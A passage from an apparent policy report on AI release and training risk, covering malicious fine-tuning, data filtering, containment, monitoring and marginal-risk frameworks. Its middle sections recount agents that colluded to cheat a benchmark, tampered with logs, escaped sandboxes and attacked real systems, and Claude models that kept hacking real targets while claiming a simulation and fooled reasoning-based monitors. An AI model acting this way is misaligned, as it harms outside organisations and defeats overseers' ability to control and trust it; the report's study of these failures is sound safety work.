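Outsiders will have trouble checking how DeepSeek applies its rules. The policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numbers, and the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin at L3. "Sufficient margin" therefore has much the same problem as "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's framework. DeepSeek does promise a statement with each model giving the main test results and the reasons for the release, which is more than many developers provide.

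DeepSeek can also easily withdraw the policy. On December 4, a day after DeepSeek published it, the news site 观察者网 noticed that it had disappeared from the company's website. The company may be revising it.

### Training a model to do its worst

Switching off the guardrails shows what a downloader gets on the first day, but not what that person could have after a month of further training. OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of further training before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

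In their method, malicious fine-tuning, they trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and then to become as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and hacking. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning while the model had access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag puzzles in an environment where it could write and run code. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure computing budget.

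The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it raised the level of biological ability available to the public only slightly, if at all. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights in August 2025. Outside experts had reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

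This is a much better test for an open release than checking whether the original model refuses. OpenAI's researchers are probably better at fine-tuning than nearly all criminals, so the test may overstate what most attackers could have done at the time.

OpenAI's estimate covers what a skilled team could do with the model's weights in mid-2025, but the weights will remain available for years, so the estimate can't give a permanent upper limit. Attackers can use better training methods as they appear, distill answers from newer models or build a better harness. A government with secret data on weapons might also get further than OpenAI did.

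The comparison with o3 was useful only because OpenAI considered o3 safe enough. A later company could run the same experiment, find that its model was weaker than a closed model rated Critical, and learn very little about whether to publish its own.

The company could test the repair model by retraining it with the reward reversed, so that it earned points when a flaw still worked. If the original model wrote a working exploit in 30% of attempts and the altered one did so in 70%, the decision to publish should depend on the 70%. The company would also have to guard the altered model carefully, because attackers would want it.

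### Removing dangerous material from the training data

If downloaders can undo refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filter looked for suspicious terms, then used a classifier to judge the documents that contained them. It added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

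The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training had often failed within a few dozen steps.

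That is a big improvement, but the attack still took little computing. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about nine hours on one high-end chip, by a common rule of thumb (six calculations per parameter per token). An attacker could easily pay for more chip time. Finding enough good text about the dangerous subject may be harder, so the filtering probably works best when that text is scarce.

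The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody gave it to them. A model that has never learned how to grow a virus may still be able to find a paper on the subject with a search tool and explain it. Filtering therefore offers less protection when a model can search the web. The information also remains on the internet, though a novice might have trouble finding the right paper without help.

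Hacking ability seems much harder to remove. When Moonshot cut hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin reported in October 2026. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The new model's failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about 83% of its improvement over the old one (48 of 57.5 percentage points). If attempts were independent, an attacker who could try twice would succeed about 96% of the time. A better harness might recover much of the loss, given how much Lbath and colleagues gained from one.

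The two results probably differ because biological threats depend more on specific facts, such as which protocol works for which virus, while hacking depends more on general skill with code. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because Deep Ignorance used small models and tested them mainly on knowledge.

观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They should publish the models' scores on cyberattack tests before and after these steps, and again after malicious fine-tuning, because a company could truthfully say it "removed the hacking data" whether the risk fell a lot or hardly at all.

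### Publishing the method

A company can keep its weights private and still publish how it made them. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 with a report on the reinforcement learning behind them, and within weeks other groups had reproduced parts of the method on small models. DeepSeek's new tiers govern weights, and it decides separately when a technical report is appropriate. It could in principle keep an L3 model on its own servers while publishing how to train one.

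Published weights gradually become outdated, but a method can become more powerful as people apply it to better models. Suppose the repair recipe multiplies the chance of a successful attack by 1.6. If a model gives an attacker a 5% chance, the recipe adds 3 percentage points. If a later model gives a 20% chance, the recipe adds 12. The multiplier may not stay the same, but a company that tested the recipe only on its current model could badly underestimate the risk of publishing it.

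Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. For attackers, the effect depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they are able to use it. For defenders, it also depends on whether a good defense exists, how much effort people put into finding it, and how easily it spreads. Their questions lead to different answers for a single software flaw and for the repair recipe:

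| Question | A report of one flaw in hospital software | The repair recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Possibly, if they search the same code | Probably, since most of its parts are ordinary |
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, if they can write an exploit | Only with a strong model, computing power and suitable training tasks |
| Does a good defense exist? | Usually a patch | No single patch, because the model can find many different flaws |
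| How easily does the defense spread? | Through a software update, if the hospital installs it | Slowly, since somebody has to fix each flaw separately |

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed too much from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders because somebody can fix it with an update. They warn that this may not hold for AI research. For example, if a paper shows how to write more convincing scams, no update can make people harder to fool.

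The argument from computer security has also weakened in its own field since 2020, as the backlog of flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers suggests. If AI systems find flaws much faster than people can fix them, publishing a better way to find flaws may help attackers first, even if defenders eventually benefit more.

Secrecy has limits too, because employees change jobs and competitors often have the same idea. If three other companies are likely to discover a method within six months, keeping it secret will probably delay its spread by six months at most. That delay could still be very valuable if hospitals use it to install patches. But outside researchers can't check a method they haven't seen, so some mistakes in it may go unnoticed for longer.

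The company can publish some parts of its work and restrict or delay others. The scoring formula is close to one that Mehta and colleagues have already published, so hiding it would achieve little. The several thousand inputs that trigger real flaws are much harder to replace, and some would work as the first step of an attack. The company could publish the formula and its results, give the tasks only to vetted researchers, and release each triggering input once most users of the affected program have installed the patch.

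## Training and internal use before any release

The company behind the repair recipe could harm a hospital through its training run even if it sells and publishes nothing. During reinforcement learning, the model runs commands, rebuilds programs and tries out patches on real computers, thousands of times. It can reach outside systems through any connection those computers have to them.

A model used internally before release is often less safe than the version customers get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that a model in development may not have finished its safety training, and that testers often switch off its safeguards.

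Developers accepted this because they assumed that an internal setting was contained. In 2026 it became clear that a developer could easily run a model on its own computers without limiting what the model could reach from them. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. Two sets of incidents, at OpenAI and Anthropic, are known in enough detail to show how the assumption was wrong.

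### Agents that were supposed to be alone

The July break-in at Hugging Face began with OpenAI's test of its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, later investigated the agents' behavior, and Greenblatt (2026) summarizes their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours, agents had worked out a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

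METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

OpenAI wrongly believed that the sandboxes cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. Contact between agents matters because one that finds a way out can tell the others. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out by itself. If 1,200 agents are kept separate, about one escapes on average. If they can share what they find, there is about a 70% chance that all of them can escape (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). A red team that tested one agent at a time would have badly underestimated the danger.

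Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on in-house use of its frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training or test run in which a model used tools.

### Models that were told it was a simulation

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. Anthropic then searched its own records. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organizations. A fourth incident, from January, turned up in August.

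In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment. All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that customers' versions have.

| Model | What it did | What it assumed |
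|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it | Everything it could reach was simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into other organizations' accounts, then stopped | It was working on a replica of the entire internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's | The company was real but part of the exercise |
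| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

The staff simply made the mistake of thinking there was no connection. The models' mistakes are harder to interpret. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted what the models wrote about their beliefs too much.

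The main evidence came from researchers restarting the Mythos 5 run at various points and changing what the model could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown single pieces of output from the same run, were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence with a bias toward continuing and had been reckless about possible harm.

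The research model usually kept attacking when Anthropic replayed the run that had first made it look better. In the original run, it had stopped as soon as it realized that its targets were real. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to clues that nobody had authorized the attack, and it attacked much less often when researchers added them.

Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't contain it, and may give it a justification for behaving badly. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is probably true, but isolation would also have hidden the bad behavior, which might then have appeared in an environment connected to outside systems.

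Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by AISI in which Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorized actions, but without a configuration error. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and knew exactly what it could reach, but they could not rely on it to stay within the task.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to be trusted with an open connection. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in this case, so it is uncertain how they would behave in a real system.

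### How OpenAI judged its own training

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped all work in which frontier models in its research clusters could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

OpenAI also announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that it was still holding back its largest planned run. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, but its announcement lists the break-in as one of two reasons for the slowdown. The other was early evidence that Astra might be a Critical model in cybersecurity.

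OpenAI didn't conclude that reinforcement learning was unacceptable. It decided that a particular run was unacceptable under the conditions it had at the time, and then worked on the conditions. As a procedure, its reasoning looks roughly like this:

1. Stop the work that combines a capable model with the means to act, such as running code or using a network.
2. Set security requirements according to what the model can do and what it could reach. OpenAI applied the strictest ones to Astra and to all hacking-related work.
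3. Let each piece of work resume when it meets its requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.
4. Monitor the work as it runs, and decide beforehand who will stop it and when.
5. Train on a smaller scale, then check how the model behaves and whether the safeguards hold.
6. Use that evidence to decide about the large run.

OpenAI later made the last step more formal, writing in its September guidelines on safety cases for training that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

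The isolation requirements are based on the assumption that something will fail. OpenAI wanted its networks arranged so that an agent that took over one service still could not reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, the permissions that accounts keep even when nobody is using them.

Monitoring starts with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to establish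 that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

That last rule is probably the most useful part of the design because it requires staff to have evidence for continuing a run. Without it, staff who want a run to finish can nearly always find a reason to wait for more evidence before stopping it.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was training models offline, and that work stopped automatically if monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. Staff could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. A manual halt helps only once somebody has noticed the problem, so the time to detect a breach now matters much more than the time to stop it.

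OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. If the attempts in a training run used $50 million of inference, monitoring them would add about $10 million. The percentage varies a lot between kinds of work, but it gives a rough idea of what making the method acceptable would cost. A training run is worth doing only if it justifies its full cost, including monitoring.

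Monitoring can also fail in the cases where it is most needed. Anthropic checked its new monitors against the three incidents it had studied in depth. It found that the live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior. But the monitors that review runs afterwards, which rely on the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A monitor that also looks at actions and internal activity, like OpenAI's, should be harder to mislead, although Anthropic's result is a reason to test this.

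In October, OpenAI reported that it had set its strongest models to attack its new containment, and that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI then described resuming frontier training with stronger defenses. The testing worked, but the gaps it found show that the first redesign wasn't enough. The next model may be better at finding gaps than the models that tested the system.

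The repair recipe would need most of these precautions. Its training system rebuilds real programs, and builds often download other people's code, so the easy choice is to leave the internet connection on. The company could instead keep copies of everything the builds need on a closed network. It should also keep the hidden tests and scoring code where the model can't reach them. A model rewarded for passing tests can earn points by repairing software or by interfering with the score, and OpenAI's agents put days of work into interfering with the score.

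### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down at an earlier stage, delaying the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027 at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage from the chief executive's November 30 essay that announced the delay. No incident had prompted it. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had at the time, and wanted at least six more weeks to improve both.

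Pretraining can be worth delaying even though a model that is learning to predict text doesn't run commands or attack anything. Pretraining produces weights that somebody could steal, and improving security after a theft does little good. It also produces the model that the company will then train to act through reinforcement learning. If the company has no good way to align that model, waiting is easier than finishing the model and leaving it unused while investors and staff ask when they can have it.

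In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the wider argument that developers can change how large the risks of AI are. He rejects the idea of a fixed chance of disaster that people must either accept or refuse. He thinks companies should slow AI development enough to do it safely, but that stopping it is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier.

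Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

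The waiting period makes in-house use a separate decision. This is sensible because a flawed model that helps build its successor could pass on its flaws. But two weeks is not long. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, and had to widen its search to about 481 million records before it was reasonably confident that there were no others as serious.

Anthropic reportedly now also assesses major algorithmic innovations for alignment and monitorability before training with them. This would catch a problem that capability tests miss. Suppose a new training algorithm lets the repair model solve the same tasks with a tenth as much written reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning would then have much less to read, but the usual measures would show only that the model scores the same and costs less to run. The company could train two small models, one with the old algorithm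 and one with the new, plant the same misbehavior in both, and compare how often the monitor catches it.

OpenAI published its own statement later the same day. It called for limits on superintelligence and proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive capability threshold. This is an if-then commitment applied to progress itself, and its weak point is again the word "sufficient". Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, read the statement as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

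### What a small run can't show

OpenAI's procedure relies on small runs to predict what a large one will do. There are two ways for that to go wrong.

Rare behavior may not appear in a small sample. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. If the repair model breaks out at the same rate, a pilot of 1,000 attempts would have about a 96% chance of showing no break-outs. The full training run, with eight attempts at each of 5,000 tasks, would produce 1.7 on average.

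The rate is very rough. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, and many of the other tests may have had no working connection. If so, the rate among runs where the model could get out was much higher. The company would learn more from tests that give the model an incentive to break out than from thousands of ordinary tasks. Anthropic has since added a test of this kind, a misconfigured exercise that can't be solved inside the permitted area.

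A larger run may also produce a different kind of model, and more attempts won't help with that. The larger model may learn to coordinate with other agents, or to recognize when it is being tested, when the small version could do neither. OpenAI acknowledges that complexity emerges at each new level of ability, and gives this as a reason safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

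Anthropic's experience supports this caution. Its tests before release gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as Mythos 5's, partly because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Its researchers later could not find a single root cause in the training, but they found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

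A developer can reduce the gap by splitting the large run into smaller steps. It could double the amount of training, stop, repeat the tests, and continue only if the results were close to what it had predicted. It would then discover a bad surprise after one step instead of after the whole run. This works best if behavior changes gradually, and it doesn't help much if the model already hides what it can do. Still, a developer that can't predict the results of the next doubling has little reason to trust its prediction for a run 50 times as large.

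### Companies that mark their own tests

In all these cases, the developer decided that it had a problem, set the standard for resuming, and judged whether it had met that standard. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects to this arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, published in September. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere chief executive has a large financial interest in concluding that training can continue.

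Anthropic's July report partly supports his objection, because the company's first account of the incidents described its models more favorably than the evidence justified. However, Anthropic found the mistake itself and published the correction, along with the full record of the worst run. Self-assessment can work when a company is willing to embarrass itself, but outsiders have no way to know whether the next company will be willing to do so.

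Outside investigators are a partial remedy. At OpenAI, three investigators worked on the company's premises for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's repost (2026) of the METR report's opening. The investigators say that OpenAI redacted some of the report but that, apart from the exceptions they flag, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. Six days is very little time to understand the behavior of 1,200 agents over a week. Anthropic's more generous agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators.

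OpenAI has since arranged for outside organizations to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring before anything goes wrong. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

Karpf (2026) doubts that monitoring by invited assessors is enough. He argues in his newsletter that independent monitoring works in banking because regulators can impose serious penalties. An assessor invited by an AI company can warn it that a training run is unsafe, but the company can start the run anyway. The company would at least find it harder to do so quietly, especially if the assessor had the right to publish.

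### Losing the lead to somebody less careful

A delay also gives rivals time. Anthropic used this argument in February when it dropped its promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed a model on its own. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

If his figures are right, a company with a three-month lead over its nearest American rival would lose nearly half of that lead. Its lead over Chinese developers would shrink by an eighth to a quarter. If the company that moved ahead trained its models with an open internet connection, the delay could increase the total risk.

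Several things weaken the objection. The careful company's lead protects people only if the company is actually careful. OpenAI was a leading developer in July, and its lead did not protect Hugging Face. A break-in also causes delays, and OpenAI had to stop work and rebuild its research systems. A rival may slow down too, or at least copy the new safeguards. Amodei expects rivals to copy them, which he calls a race to the top.

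Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less convinced by the last point. He thinks Anthropic's standards remain far too low, and that by competing at the frontier it encourages others to speed up as well as to be safer. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow Chinese developers, such as chip controls, and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

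The objection is therefore strongest against a long delay with no clear purpose. It is fairly weak against a delay of a few weeks to disconnect a training system from the internet, which a careful company should want to do even if every rival is reckless. Companies could make such delays easier to defend by tying them to a result instead of a date. For example, if Anthropic's security isn't good enough in January, waiting six weeks would not by itself justify starting.

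### Does the EU's law reach a test?

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research.

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a provider puts them on the market or into service. The July agents were taking an internal test, and Anthropic's exercises were of a kind it regularly runs before release. On a plain reading, both appear to be activity that lawmakers meant to exempt. The exemption seems reasonable, because a university laboratory shouldn't need a product-safety file for every experiment and developers shouldn't have a legal incentive to test less.

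The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Supporters of a wider reading could cite this limit when a model attacks a real company, but a company that connected its model to the internet by mistake wasn't conducting such a trial.

A better argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. It would be strange to mention development if everything before release were exempt. The two provisions might be consistent if the duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market and then cover how it developed that model. Under that reading, a break-in by a model during development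 could count against its provider only if the model later went on sale.

That would be a poor result for safety, since the victim is just as badly off either way. It might also encourage companies to keep their most dangerous models in-house. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations in the EU and California, leaves room for this. Its risk processes apply to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. That exception fits the July break-in fairly well, though.

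The Commission may soon have to take a position. It was planning to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. Even if the exemption applies, it only removes duties under the AI Act, and Article 2 says that exempt research must still comply with other EU law. If the repair model broke into a French hospital during training, the company might have no product for the Act to regulate, but the hospital could still sue.

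## Comparing the risk with what already exists

Developers often defend a risky step by pointing out that much of the danger already exists. If a gang can find the same flaws with another company's model, keeping the repair model off the market may protect nobody. A step's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists. Its absolute risk is all the risk that remains after safeguards, whatever other companies are doing. A hospital cares about the absolute risk, but the company could have prevented only the marginal risk by holding back.

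### Three baselines

To calculate the marginal risk of a step, an assessor has to decide what the world would look like without it. The usual baselines are a world without AI, the tools and models people can get today, and the models rivals will soon release.

The criminal group from the earlier example has an 8% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with the repair model. Suppose no rival sells anything better than the company's current model yet, but one will release a model in six months that gives the group a 7% chance. The company refuses to launch anything that adds more than two percentage points to the risk.

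| Baseline | The group's chance without the repair model | What the repair model adds | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 2% | 6 points | No |
| Tools and models available today | 5% | 3 points | No |
| The rival's next model | 7% | 1 point | Yes |

The model and the gang are the same in every row. If the limit were four points, the repair model would also pass when compared with today's tools. A company that chooses its baseline after seeing the results can therefore often decide whether its model passes.

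The best baseline for judging a single launch is usually the set of tools an attacker can actually get today. A hacking model that OpenAI offers to vetted customers doesn't count if the attacker would fail the vetting. Comparing against a world without AI is useful for a government that wants to know how much AI has changed the danger to hospitals, but it is a poor guide to a single launch because the company can't bring that world back by withholding one model.

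Comparisons with future releases are the easiest to abuse. The rival may launch late, add better safeguards or cancel its release. Even if it launches on time, the repair model would lead to extra damage until then. If 100 such groups attack each year, 50 would attack in the first six months, and they would have about 1.5 more successes with the repair model than with the current one (50 × 0.03). The rival may also be making the same forecast about the company. Both could then launch because each expects the other to, even though neither would have launched first.

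### Six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess marginal risk in six steps. They were writing about models with open weights, but an assessor can use the steps for other releases too. One of their worked examples, automated vulnerability detection, is close to the repair recipe:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In the example, attackers ranging from lone hackers to governments use a model to find flaws in software.
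2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers were automating this search long before language models, for instance with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders who report flaws, and protect systems in layers so that one unpatched flaw doesn't expose everything.
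4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully automated the search with an open model, although sellers on the dark web were advertising tools for it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Language models had already helped a popular fuzzer test more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
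6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The example assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made of people without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open image models let people with no skill make them of anyone they chose. Many of those models run on a phone, and there were already victims. So comparing a release with existing tools doesn't automatically excuse it.

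For hacking, the sixth step has turned out to be the most useful, because it shows what would make the 2024 verdict out of date. Defenders sometimes get the best tools first, but the maintainers in Anthropic's ledger can't patch flaws as fast as the reports arrive, and GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network on its own. An assessor who repeated the exercise today would need new evidence about the added risk and the defenses. The existing risk has also risen because anyone can now download a strong hacking model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a recipe that would have added a lot of risk in 2024 might add only a little now.

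The same comparison works with other baselines. If the company wanted to publish the repair model's weights, it could compare that with offering the model as a service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, since a host may be unable to tell attackers from defenders. If a gang can already get most of what it wants from the hosted model, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to. But that may be a better reason to fix the hosted model than to publish the weights.

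### What the earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. All seven at least partly described a threat, but the studies of phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. Three left out existing defenses, two left out the existing risk, and four didn't state their uncertainties and assumptions.

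The study of biological weapons, for example, found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. People could also find such information on the internet, so the result didn't show that the models had made anyone more dangerous.

Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk to society. A lack of evidence for added risk isn't evidence of safety, though a company defending a launch may be tempted to treat it that way. If nobody has run a trial, the company can truthfully say "there is no evidence of marginal risk" whether its model is harmless or dangerous.

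A complete analysis still wouldn't settle whether to release a model. The method provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, or to count what people lose if the company withholds it. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### From an emergency exception to a policy

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, made an exception for careless rivals only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, the second version widened this exception by letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

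Until Version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but reserved the right to weaken them. It now promises more modest safeguards regardless of what others do, and stronger ones only if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund note that the new version didn't lower any safeguards already in place.

Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company has to report the absolute risk that remains for each threat it covers. It must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk, even if they add little to what other companies' models already do. If it decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it also has to explain:

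- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or advancing them;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve Anthropic's risk reports. If marginal reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. This is a sensible precaution, because such reasoning is very convenient for a company under commercial pressure.

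But Anthropic decides for itself whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major role. Its August 2026 report rated the risks it covered as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models it considered was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that can defend a rating of "low" never needs the extra approval, which gives it another reason to prefer that rating.

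These rules might not help much with the repair recipe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) welcomes the coverage of both absolute and marginal risk but finds it odd that hacking is not among the core threats, which are misaligned models, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on what its rivals do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

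| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety | To be at least as careful as those competitors, and to delay until it is |
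| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

There is a large gap between the first two situations. If Anthropic has two close rivals and one of them is careless, it has promised no delay. But in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate (Anthropic, 2026, update log). It did so in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

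OpenAI's 2025 framework has a shorter clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause soon after it appeared.

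When the clause applies, the requirement to be more protective than the rival is weak, because almost any safeguards are better than none. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but how much it restricts a company depends on the baseline. A company that compares each adjustment only with the previous one could approve many small increases in risk that add up. The clause may also change, since OpenAI planned to involve outside organizations in revising its framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

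### The collective-action argument

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the total danger depends on every developer. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

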